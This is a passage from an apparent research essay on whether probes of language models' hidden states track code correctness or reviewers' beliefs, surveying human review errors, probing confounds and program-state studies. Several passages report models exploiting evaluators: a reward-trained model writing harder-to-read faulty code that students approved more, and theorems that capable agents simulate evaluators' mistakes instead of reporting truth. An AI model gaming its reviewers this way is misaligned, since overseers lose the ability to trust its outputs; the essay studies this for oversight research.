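Judging correctness requires a specification, and people misread specifications too. Kaufman and colleagues took 26 functions from HumanEval and paired each with a correct and an incorrect assertion written by a language model. Programmers correctly identified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each, an assertion that a programmer accepted had about a 59% chance of being correct. Programmers' confidence was around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

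The widest gap was on the task of returning the sorted common elements of two lists, the same task on which ChatGPT's program lost the sorted order. The incorrect assertion keeps duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion accepts only [1, 1]. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% recognised the correct one. For a function called match_parens the pattern was reversed, and only 18% recognised the correct assertion. Each of these figures rests on fewer than twenty judgements, but they show that people both miss incorrect assertions and fail to recognise correct ones.

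Explanations in plain English didn't help overall. Programmers were less accurate with comments that left out part of what an assertion required than with exact comments, and more confident than with no comment. Kaufman and colleagues designed the experiment to study comments and found the gap between correct and incorrect assertions during analysis, so that result deserves replication. The gap matters for formal verification because someone has to read the specification.

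### Reviewing code with more time and tools

People still make these errors when they have more time and can run the code. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and asked other contractors to review the result. Ordinary ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code, both caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. If anything, the selection of bugs favoured the humans, because the contractors who planted them were asked to check that a model had missed each one at least once in three attempts. McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to brief reviews, then to missing knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They add that better reviewers surely exist. The human reviews reported far fewer nonexistent bugs than the models' reviews, so the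 humans erred mostly by approving faulty code.

The same work shows how much a belief label can depend on the labeler's tools. McAleese and colleagues re-examined ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT had found a problem and a contractor could read its criticism, the contractor substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without criticism, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating 6% of the time. Some of that difference comes from looking only at answers in which CriticGPT found a problem. But on the contest problems, where a test suite supplied the truth label, contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and the model's criticism made no significant difference.

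Security faults are easy to miss because the program still does what its author asked. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave five programming tasks to 47 participants, 33 of whom had an AI assistant. One task was to open a file only if it lies inside a directory called /safedir. A common answer checked whether the path starts with "/safedir". That check accepts "/safedir/../secret.txt", although the two dots lead back out of the directory. McAleese and colleagues show a GPT-4 solution to the same task that resolves the dots first but would still accept files in a neighbouring directory called "/safedir2".

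Only 12% of participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution to this task, compared with 29% of those without it. But on every task, participants with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than those without it did. The study used an early assistant, and only 14 people worked without it. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The overconfidence is the more useful finding here, because asking programmers whether their code is secure would yield many labels for beliefs that are false.

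Outside these experiments, people usually review AI-written code less thoroughly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that, of 116 people surveyed, 25% read every line of AI-written code before running it, and all but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), just over half of the accounts from scientists who program mention running the code, 3% mention automated tests and 2% mention review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their checks was not reliably related to which checks they had made. Both surveys rely on what people remember and report, so they give no error rate per program, but they suggest that "a reviewer approved it" often means that someone ran the code and the output looked right.

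### Which errors a model could learn

A model can learn to predict a human error if some feature of the program or its behaviour correlates with that error across many reviewers. The best-supported example is people's reliance on easy inputs. A rule of two simple tests predicted students' verdicts nearly as well as another student could, and training against that rule produced programs that passed tests the students had not yet written. The trained model could have done this without representing the students, because a program that works on easy inputs will pass most easy tests, whoever writes them. Its behaviour shows that the error is regular enough to exploit, but not whether any part of the hidden state tracks belief.

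Misreadings that come from small code patterns should also be predictable, because the patterns are visible in the text. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's perplexity on Java code with earlier recordings of a brain response associated with confusion, taken from 24 programmers as they read the code. A token's perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 1% has a perplexity of 100. The two measures had a correlation of 0.47 across the confusing snippets and 0.05 across the clean ones.

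The model's predictions therefore carry some information about where readers have trouble. But the brain response also occurs when a sentence ends in an unexpected but sensible way, so the correlation may only reflect that the model and readers find the same code surprising, not that they make the same mistake. To predict a belief label, a model must also produce the reader's wrong answer. That answer is easy to work out for `3 + V1++` by incrementing V1 too early, but it may be harder for many other patterns.

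Programmers' errors about specifications are partly predictable. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers had about twice the odds of judging an assertion correctly if it contained a type check or an arithmetic equality, and lower odds if it contained an "if … then" condition. Ten other programmers, who thought aloud, often compared an assertion with the function's description clause by clause. Programmers who do this will tend to accept an assertion whose clauses all seem to match, even if its logic is wrong.

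Errors that depend on one person's knowledge are harder to learn from the code alone. Whether a reviewer spots the misuse of a library depends on whether they know the library, and general experience may be a poor guide: in the data from Kaufman and colleagues, neither years of programming nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. Averaging several reviewers makes the label steadier. If two single verdicts have a correlation of *r*, and reviewers are interchangeable, the averages of two separate panels of *k* reviewers should have a correlation of

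*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With the 0.63 that Wen and colleagues found, panels of three would reach 0.84 and panels of five would reach 0.89. Averaging largely cancels out individual lapses, but errors that most reviewers share remain.

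## How to tell a representation of truth from a representation of belief

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on labels from tests or proofs, and the probe classifies new programs well. The researcher would like to conclude that the model represents whether a program is correct, and not merely whether people would approve it. That inference needs four premises:

- The truth label and the belief label differ on some of the programs.
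- On those programs, the probe's scores follow the truth label.
- No third property, such as the difficulty of the task, explains the scores.
- The model uses the information that the probe reads.

High accuracy on an ordinary dataset establishes none of them.

### Cases on which the labels differ

Take 1,000 programs, of which 500 are correct. Reviewers reject 50 of the correct programs and approve 150 of the faulty ones.

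| | Reviewers approve | Reviewers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 50 |
| Faulty | 150 | 350 |

This gives 200 disagreement cases. The numbers are invented, but the 20% error rate is lower than the 31% to 46% that Wen and colleagues measured among their students.

Suppose reviewers judge 800 of 1,000 programs correctly, and one probe copies their verdicts exactly. It matches the truth label on those 800 programs and on none of the other 200, so its accuracy is 80%. A second probe follows the truth but makes random errors on 20% of programs. It gets 640 of the 800 right and 160 of the 200, so its accuracy is also 80%. A researcher who reports only overall accuracy cannot tell the two probes apart, even though the first scores 0% and the second 80% on the 200 programs that reviewers misjudged.

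Accuracy on the disagreement cases can mislead. Of the 200 programs, 150 are faulty, so a probe that labels every program faulty gets 75% of them right. AUROC within the disagreement cases avoids this problem. It is 0.5 for that probe, 0 for the copy of the reviewers and 0.8 for the noisy truth probe. A small number of cases can also mislead, because with ten balanced cases, a probe that labels programs at random gets eight or more right about one time in 18.

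Errors in the truth labels also concentrate in the disagreement cases. Suppose the tests wrongly fail 40 of the 500 correct programs, chosen at random. Reviewers approve 36 of the 40, and each of those 36 looks like a faulty program that a reviewer wrongly approved. Only 4% of the truth labels are wrong, but 36 of the 232 apparent disagreements, or 16%, are not real. If a researcher can check only some labels by hand, the apparent disagreements are the most useful ones to check.

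### Which label the scores follow

Training a probe on accurate truth labels does not guarantee that it follows truth on the disagreement cases. A simple model, adapted from one that Lu uses, shows why. Let *t* be +1 for a correct program and −1 for a faulty one, and let *b* be +1 if reviewers approve it and −1 if they reject it. Suppose the hidden state is

*h* = *t***u** + *b***v** + everything else

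where **u** is the direction that carries correctness and **v** the direction that carries approval. In the example above, reviewers approve 450 of the 500 correct programs and reject 50, so the average hidden state of the correct programs contains **u** + 0.8**v**. The average for the faulty programs contains −**u** − 0.4**v**. If everything else averages out, the difference-of-means direction is

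θ = 2**u** + 1.2**v**

The probe contains a large share of **v**, even though the researcher never used a reviewer's verdict, because correct programs are usually approved. If **u** and **v** are at right angles, θ ranks the correct but rejected programs above the faulty but approved ones only when 2|**u**|² exceeds 1.2|**v**|². Once the approval signal is about 1.3 times as strong as the correctness signal, a probe trained on perfect truth labels tracks belief rather than truth wherever the two differ.

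Giving the four groups in the table equal weight removes **v**. Among the approved programs, the researcher subtracts the average representation of the faulty programs from that of the correct ones, then does the same among the rejected programs. Averaging the two differences gives 2**u**. This requires enough disagreement cases in the training data as well as the test data.

Lu built directions in this way, using the model's judgement of its own answer instead of a reviewer's verdict, but this correction did not fix the correctness direction. When Lu trained on mathematics and tested on films, or the reverse, the judgement direction separated endorsed from rejected answers in all eight comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction ranked the conflicting answers the wrong way round in all eight, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. Even on new questions from the same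 subject, its AUROC was below 0.5 in seven of eight cases.

One possible explanation is that **u** and **v** overlap. Along 2**u**, the correct but rejected group scores above the wrong but endorsed group by 4(|**u**|² − **u**·**v**). This difference is negative if endorsing an answer moves the hidden state further along **u** than correctness does. Subtracting from **u** its component along **v** to get a new vector **w** would then help, because the difference along 2**w** is 4|**w**|², which is never negative. But if the overlap is large, **w** is short and noise can easily obscure it.

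### Changing the program, then changing the reviewer

Programs that fool reviewers differ from other programs in many ways, so a researcher who only collects cases where the reviewer's belief is wrong ends up with all those differences in the data. An experiment can instead create the disagreement between truth and belief by changing one thing at a time. In one half of the test, the researcher changes what the program does but keeps its appearance and the reviewer the same. In the other half, the researcher changes only the description of the reviewer.

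A binary search that computes the midpoint as (low + high) / 2 suits this test because the same lines can be correct or faulty. The prompt describes a reviewer and a program that must search lists of two billion items. It also specifies either that integers have no upper limit or that they cannot exceed 2,147,483,647.

| Described reviewer | No limit on integers | Limited integers |
|---|---|---|
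| Has never heard of overflow | correct, approves | faulty, approves |
| Checks for overflow | correct, approves | faulty, rejects |
| Thinks this sum overflows in every language | correct, rejects | faulty, rejects |

A truth-tracking score should fall from the middle column to the right-hand column in every row, and it should not depend on the reviewer. A score that tracks the described reviewer's belief should stay level across the top and bottom rows. With limited integers, it should be lower for a reviewer who checks for overflow than for one who has never heard of it.

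A score that doesn't change across the six cells is harder to interpret. The program looks the same in every cell, so a probe for readability would give this result. So would a probe for what a typical programmer thinks, if the prompt's description of one particular reviewer doesn't affect it. The two-way test therefore covers only beliefs that the prompt attributes to somebody. Testing for the typical programmer's belief still requires verdicts from real programmers.

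The wording of the prompt can also change the scores. "Has never heard of overflow" might lower a score because it suggests an amateur project. A researcher can check this by giving the same reviewer a search that always skips the last item, which this reviewer would notice. A belief-tracking score should then indicate rejection, while a score that depends only on the wording will shift as it did before. Similarly, mentioning the integer limit should not lower a truth-tracking score for a program that computes low + (high − low) / 2, which gives the right position without overflowing.

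Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, ran an experiment like the second half of this test on short stories. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or does not. The pitcher contains almond milk in both versions, but Noor's belief about it differs. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B. Probes on many heads could predict what was actually in the pitcher. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. On some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of fact and belief.

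The stories state the swap outright, so the model only has to keep track of it. With a program, the model has to work out whether there is a fault, and it may fail. A flat score in the first half of the test could mean that the model never found the overflow, so it helps to ask the model separately what the program does on a long list.

### Readability, difficulty and memorisation

A probe trained on reviewers' verdicts may not represent anyone's belief. Suppose half the programs use a familiar style, and reviewers approve 80% of those but only 40% of the rest. A probe that detects only familiar style would correctly predict 70% of the verdicts. It would do no better than chance among programs in the same style, so comparing equally readable programs would reveal the problem.

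Less readable code can even get more approval. Wen and colleagues' reward-trained model wrote faulty programs that were harder to follow, and the students approved more of them. A "belief" probe that had learned to score readable code higher would have predicted fewer approvals.

Truth labels have the same weakness. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) use the example of adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. The faulty program steps through the odd positions instead, but it also has different variable names and uses a loop and a running total, while the correct program fits on one line. A direction built from many such pairs may reflect any of these differences. However, directions built from pairs that differed only in the fault ranked the benchmark's programs no better.

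#### Comparing programs for the same problem

A probe can also score well by tracking the difficulty of the problem, which is neither truth nor belief. Suppose 9 of 10 programs for an easy problem are correct, but only 1 of 10 for a hard problem. A probe that gives every program for the easy problem the same high score and every program for the hard problem the same low score has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 programs. If the researcher compares only programs for the same problem, the AUROC drops to 0.5, because the probe cannot tell a correct program from a faulty one on either problem.

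Campos and colleagues found something close to this. For the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on hidden states from the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code, had an AUROC of 0.891. A probe that read the hidden state after the model had seen the finished program reached 0.886. Among programs for the same problem, the AUROCs were 0.514 and 0.553, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Difficulty did not explain everything, since the second kind of probe reached 0.77 on this same-problem comparison for another model, gpt-oss-20b. That fell to 0.61 when the probe was trained on one programming language and tested on another.

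Within-problem comparison also works when training a probe. For each problem, a researcher subtracts the hidden state of a faulty program from that of a correct one, which cancels any constant contribution from the problem. Lu applied this method to questions and answers, and the judgement direction still transferred better than the correctness direction in all eight comparisons. Question difficulty therefore does not explain why the probes followed the model's judgement.

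#### Removing a confound's linear effect

Some properties, such as length, vary among programs for the same problem. The usual way to remove a property's effect is to fit a straight line that predicts the probe's score from the property, then keep only the part of each score that the line does not predict. If each extra line of code lowers the score by 0.1 on average, a program ten lines longer than average gets 1 added back. After Lu removed the effects of answer length and of the probability that the model gave to the answer's text, the judgement direction kept its advantage in all eight comparisons, by 0.180 to 0.751 in AUROC.

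This correction works only for properties that the researcher measured, and it removes only linear effects. If reviewers accept anything under 20 lines and reject anything longer, a linear correction for length leaves part of length's effect in place. Correcting for length can also remove some of the evidence about correctness, for example when faulty programs are short because they omit a necessary check.

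#### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Grammar doesn't help predict random labels, so the probe has to memorise each word's label.

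| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. The neural network is slightly more accurate on the real task, but it does nearly as well on labels with no linguistic meaning, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

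Control tasks can be applied to programs if each problem gets one random label that all its programs share. A stricter version shuffles the real labels among each problem's programs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both versions, but with positions in a chain of reasoning instead of problems. Its probes beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

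Probes are especially likely to memorise disagreement cases because there are usually few of them. A linear probe on hidden states of 4,000 numbers can perfectly fit almost any labelling of 200 training programs, so only its accuracy on programs outside the training set counts as evidence.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the control's assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels. The paper's method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, reached 74% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective method compared. Another test in the same paper suggested otherwise. Even a perfectly selective probe may track belief or readability rather than truth, because a control task helps to show that the hidden states supply the information, but not what the information is about.

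### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Levinstein and Herrmann explain the last premise with a stock forecaster whose uncle is always wrong. When the uncle says a price will rise, the forecaster predicts a fall and does well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, and he keeps buying the wrong stocks. Similarly, a probe can turn a pattern in the hidden states into accurate predictions about programs even if the model doesn't use the pattern or uses it for something else.

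The philosopher Harding gives three conditions for a pattern to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be able to be wrong. The last condition matters for code. If a model represents the faulty binary search as correct, it should act on that error, for instance by predicting that a search of a two-billion-item list will succeed.

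To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the hidden state and watch the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues did this with the directions from their stories. Unmodified, Mistral-7B correctly answered 33% of questions about a mistaken character's belief. Adding a direction for "true according to the character but false in fact" raised this to 66%, while adding a random direction left it at 33%. The first direction also lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on characters whose beliefs were correct. The model's answers therefore depend on something close to what the probe found.

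Part of a model's hidden state can control its answer while containing almost no usable information about whether that answer is right. Campos and colleagues searched for a small subspace, described by six numbers, that controls whether a model answers "yes" or "no" when asked if a program is correct. They copied those six numbers from the model's hidden state for one program into its hidden state for another, and at some layers of gpt-oss-20b the answer followed over 90% of the time. When they used the same numbers to predict whether the model's answer was right for programs in a new language, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than with random subspaces.

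In a more demanding intervention, the researcher would ask the model what the program will print and, separately, what a named reviewer will think of it. Moving the hidden state along a truth direction should change the predicted output, but not the predicted verdict if the reviewer could not have noticed the fault. Moving it along a belief direction should change the predicted verdict but not the predicted output. If both answers change together, the direction probably mixes truth and belief, or represents something more general such as approval.

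### Holding both representations and reporting only one

A model can represent both truth and belief. Its training text includes programs followed by their output, which requires information about what the program does to predict, and programs followed by people's comments, which requires information about what people notice. Predicting a reviewer's mistake may require both, since a model can predict that a reviewer will miss an overflow by representing the overflow and the reviewer's ignorance of it. Finding a representation of belief with a probe is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a representation of truth, or vice versa. In the vector model above, **u** and **v** are both present in every hidden state.

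A model whose hidden states represent the truth may still not report it in its answers, because later layers compute the answer and training shapes them to produce whatever earned a reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves two theorems that generalise the argument about human simulators. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that meets the paper's definition of "robustly capable" simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, training may still produce a simulator. Both theorems concern the agent's answers, but a simulator might well need to represent the facts accurately to predict the evaluator's mistakes.

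*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives an example of a model's answers diverging from its hidden states. It fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions answered in the character of a historical figure. The fine-tuned model replied in character 98% of the time when asked who it was. The paper also applies a truth probe to false claims that the figure would have believed, such as the belief among Darwin's contemporaries that light travels through an ether. After fine-tuning, the scores of these claims rose by only 0.05 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

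The persona also affected the truth probe's scores. When a prompt assigned the model a historical role, the scores fell for every kind of statement, but they fell less for falsehoods the figure would have believed than for falsehoods the figure would have rejected. This held for all 15 historical personas. If the scores tracked only truth, they would have fallen equally for both kinds of falsehood, so even a probe that mostly passes the reviewer half of the two-way test may partly track the speaker's beliefs.

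### Probing both labels on the same programs

The most direct evidence would come from running a set of programs, collecting people's verdicts on them, and training probes for both labels. No study seems to have done this. Lu's experiments have the right structure, but they use mathematics and film questions, and the competing label is the model's own judgement. Campos and colleagues probe for two labels on the same programs, but the second label is whether the model's verdict is right, and no person judges the code.

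The experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest because it has both test results and students' verdicts. But they trained their probe on neither and, in their main results, tested it only against correctness. Their materials would still suit the missing study. If the students' error rates apply to the 500 programs as they stand, about 190 are disagreement cases, nearly as many as in the invented example above.

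A follow-up could feed these programs to an unmodified model, train one probe on the test results and another on the verdicts, and compare them on disagreement cases from problems that neither probe was trained on. It would need stronger tests, and verdicts from several more reviewers per program, because some of the 190 disagreement cases will be one student's mistake. It should also compare programs from the same version of the model. The reward-trained version writes in a recognisably different style and received more approval, so a probe could predict part of that approval just by detecting which version wrote the code.

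## Internal representations of what a program does

A program's *state* is the set of values its variables hold at one moment. After the line `x = 3 + 4`, for example, x holds 7. Running the program is enough to determine its state, with no specification needed, so state is the easiest place to look for truth-tracking.

### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, which Charles Jin and Martin Rinard first posted in 2023, studies a model that was never shown those states. The programs are in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid with obstacles. The version they used has no loops or conditions, only five instructions: move, turnLeft, turnRight, putMarker and pickMarker.

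Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text listed the five starting grids, the five final grids and then the program. They trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch to predict the next token of these texts. The texts never show a grid partway through a program. Given five new pairs of starting and final grids, the trained model wrote a program that turned every starting grid into its final grid 92.4% of the time.

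As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard recorded its hidden states, averaged over the layers. They also ran the unfinished program to see where the robot was after each instruction. Probes then had to predict three things from the hidden state: which way the robot faced, how far it was from its starting square, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2% (the geometric mean of the three accuracies), a small neural network with one hidden layer 79.1%, and one with two hidden layers 82.3%. Each hidden state comes from just before the model writes the instruction, so the probe has to predict the result of an instruction not yet in the text.

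There is also some evidence that the model plans ahead. The largest probe scored 77.3% at predicting the state two instructions later, while a baseline that assumed the true current state would not change scored 75.6%. For the state one instruction later, however, the baseline scored 83.9% and the probe 79.2%.

Jin and Rinard repeated these measurements throughout training. In the first half, only about 10% of the model's programs were correct. At one point it answered every puzzle with nine pickMarker instructions, so the robot never moved and a probe had almost nothing to learn. The programs then became more varied, and the probes' scores fell to their lowest point. In the last quarter of training, the share of correct programs rose from 25% to over 90%, and the probes' scores rose too. Over the second half, the linear probe's score accounted for 90% of the variance in the share of correct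 programs. This is weak evidence on its own, because two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated.

### Changing what the instructions mean

A probe might get these scores even if the model represents nothing about how the robot moves. If the hidden states encode only the starting grids and the instructions so far, the probe could learn the rules of movement from the correct positions it is trained on and then compute the position itself. Control tasks with random labels cannot test for this, because random labels follow no rules that a probe could learn.

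Jin and Rinard instead changed the rules:

1. They kept the model's programs and the hidden states they had already recorded.
2. They gave the instructions new meanings. In the "flip" version, turnLeft and turnRight trade places. In the "adversarial" version all five change, so that move turns the robot left and turnRight moves it forward.
3. They ran the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, which produced new positions and directions.
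4. They trained new probes to predict these new states from the old hidden states.

A robot facing north runs the program `move, turnRight, move`. Under the original rules, it ends one square north and one square east of its start, facing east. Under the flip rules, it ends one square north and one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial rules, it turns left, moves forward and turns left again, so it ends one square west, facing south.

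If the hidden states hold only a list of instructions, the new probes have the same task as the old ones and should do about as well. If the hidden states hold the robot's position, a new probe has to convert a position computed under one set of rules into a position under another, and should do worse. The flip conversion should be the easier one, because without obstacles the flipped path mirrors the original.

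| Probe | Original rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the new rules, and worst under the adversarial ones. The gap between the original and flip scores also widened as the model got better at writing programs. Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states contain more than a record of the text.

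I find the flip result more convincing than the adversarial one, although it is smaller, because the adversarial rules may be harder to predict for some sets of programs and easier for others. Jin and Rinard suggest this because the adversarial gap fluctuated early in training and was often negative, while the flip gap stayed near zero. A probe that can mirror a position loses little under the flip rules even if the model tracks the robot perfectly, so the 1.7-point drop for the largest probe doesn't measure how much the model represents.

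The experiment does not rule out another explanation, that the hidden states merely copy the final grids from the prompt. Those grids show where the robot ends up under the original rules, so copying them could help the original probe more than the new ones. Jin and Rinard also never altered a hidden state to see whether the model would then write a different program, so they did not show that the model uses the information the probes extract.

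The training texts contain random programs and grids but no human opinions about them, so these probes are not tracking human belief. The experiment is therefore good evidence that learning to predict text can produce some representation of what a program does. It does not show whether a probe would track what a program does or what people believe it does in a model that was also trained on human discussion of code.

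### Following a value through a program

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) altered the hidden states of a small model they had trained on programs of 16 assignments followed by a question about one variable. If a program contains `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and the question is about `z`, the model has to follow the chain back to 8. Chains had up to four steps, and the programs included other chains as distractions. The model answered correctly on over 99.9% of new programs.

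Wu and colleagues ran the model on a second program, in which the 8 was a different number, say 3, to find where the model stores the value. They copied the hidden state of one token at one layer from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from 8 to 3, that hidden state carries the value. By doing this for different tokens and layers, they found that the value moves from one assignment in the chain to the next through successive layers. They also found a part of the hidden state, described by ten numbers, that carries the value. Replacing only that part produced the intended change 92% of the time.

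Wu and colleagues trained linear probes on the same model to read every variable's value from the hidden state at the end of each line, and these gave a very different impression. In the best layer, the probes got 31% of the assigned variables right and recovered the complete state only 9% of the time. The two results are compatible because the model doesn't have to collect all the values in one place. It can leave each value at its own line and retrieve it when it reaches the question.

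Early in training, the model also learned a shortcut of answering with the number on the first line, which helped it reach 56% accuracy. It later learned to follow chains, but it still used the shortcut when the answer was on the first line. Its accuracy on those programs fell sharply when they were much shorter or longer than the training programs. The near-perfect test score did not reveal this because the shortcut matched the true answer on programs of the usual length.

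#### Python programs and larger models

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, looked for the outputs of short Python programs in the hidden states of 16 existing models. They ran 24,300 programs to get the correct answers, each a single digit, and compared two ways of reading the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The first was a linear probe at each layer. The second was to copy the hidden state into a run of the same model whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers finish. If the model then gives the right digit, its later layers can use the information in the hidden state.

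The probe usually succeeded first. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it was first right an average of 10.7 layers, or 38% of the model's depth, before the first layer where both methods were right. Some of these first successes must be luck, since independent random guesses among ten digits would be right at least once in 28 layers about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings held when they required two or three correct layers in a row. This reduces the concern about luck, but neighbouring layers tend to give similar answers, so a lucky guess could still repeat.

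In many programs, both methods found the right answer at some layer, but the model still gave a wrong one. The share of such cases rose from 25.4% to 47.5% as arithmetic programs grew from two steps to four. When Chen and colleagues reinserted the earlier hidden state at a later layer, the model gave the right answer in 47.8% of these cases, averaged across program types. A model's output can therefore be wrong even when an earlier layer held the true result in a usable form.

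The evidence is much weaker for ordinary Python functions. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran the reference solutions from HumanEval and MBPP and recorded variables' final values. Their probes found the right value roughly 28% to 37% of the time across four code models. That is well above the 10% expected from guessing among all the possible values, but not clearly better than picking one of the values visible in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time.

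The same method did work on simpler programs that required the model to track the value. When a model gave a wrong value, the probe found the right one far more often than chance. But it never did better than the model's own scores for the possible answers, and the right value was often the model's second choice. So a probe can contradict the model's answer without adding any information to the model's full output. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their tests on real code had too little statistical power to rule out a representation of state. Some of the data and scripts behind the paper are not public.

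### Models trained on execution traces

Some models learn from program states directly. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Meta's Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and learned from execution traces of more than 120 million functions. Each trace lists the lines in the order they ran, with the variables' values at every step. The model predicts a program's output by writing such a trace.

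Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that a code world model predicted the output correctly for 85.0% of the programs in one benchmark and 91.4% in another. Text values caused a disproportionate share of the errors. When five operations were nested, the model got every example right for numbers, lists and other non-text types, but only 25% right for text. Rahmani attributes this to the way the same characters can become different tokens in different surroundings. The separator "-." is one token on its own, but that token does not occur in the tokens for "a-.-.b", so the model fails to split the text there. A person would not have this trouble, so these errors track neither the truth nor anything people are likely to believe.

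In another test, the model had to follow up to 128 reorderings of five variables. Without help, it failed on the longest sequences, mostly because it miscopied the next line of code. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model had the right values 90% of the time after 128 steps.

An overseer can compare such a written trace with a real run without using a probe. Probes would instead test whether the hidden states still contain the right value when the model writes a wrong one. Researchers seem so far to have examined what these models write rather than their hidden states.

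### When symbols lose their usual meaning

In all these programs, the instructions have their usual meanings, so a model could do well by relying on how similar code normally behaves. *Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that models reconstruct program state from patterns in text rather than simulate execution, but it offers no experiment to distinguish the two. One way to distinguish them is to write programs in which familiar symbols do something unfamiliar.

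*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) tested how models continue Python programs that begin by swapping two built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, for example, `print` measures the length of a list and `len` displays it. The models tended to favour code that used the names in their normal sense, and in some model families the larger models were more confident in the wrong code. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

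*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test called PLSemanticsBench. Each prompt contains a program in a small C-like language and formal rules defining every symbol, and the model has to work out the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar operators, so + subtracts, − adds and < means "greater than". In another, the operators and keywords keep their functions but are written in letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly any code or text contains. If models struggled only because the notation was unfamiliar, the new letters should lower their accuracy at least as much as the swapped operators do.

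On programs written by people, with the rules in one of the two notations tested, accuracy was as follows.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 89% | 2% | 59% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Most of the models had far more trouble with a familiar symbol in a new role than with a symbol they had rarely seen. They could match the formal rules to English descriptions almost perfectly, so they had not simply failed to understand the notation. The notation still mattered, though, because QwQ got 71% of the swapped programs right with the other notation and only 7% with this one.

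Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect score did not extend to long, deeply nested, randomly generated programs. Its accuracy on these was 69% with the usual meanings, 39% with swapped meanings and 47% with unfamiliar letters. Unfamiliar letters lowered accuracy almost as much as swapped meanings did, so conflict with habit explains only part of the drop from 69% to 39%. Thimmaiah and colleagues tested eleven models, all older than today's best, so these scores don't show the limits of current models.

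#### What a probe would add

Both experiments measure what models write. A model that gives a wrong answer may never have applied the new rule, or it may have computed the right value and then lost it, as happened in the Python programs that Chen and colleagues studied. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the wrong answer was the one the usual meanings would give.

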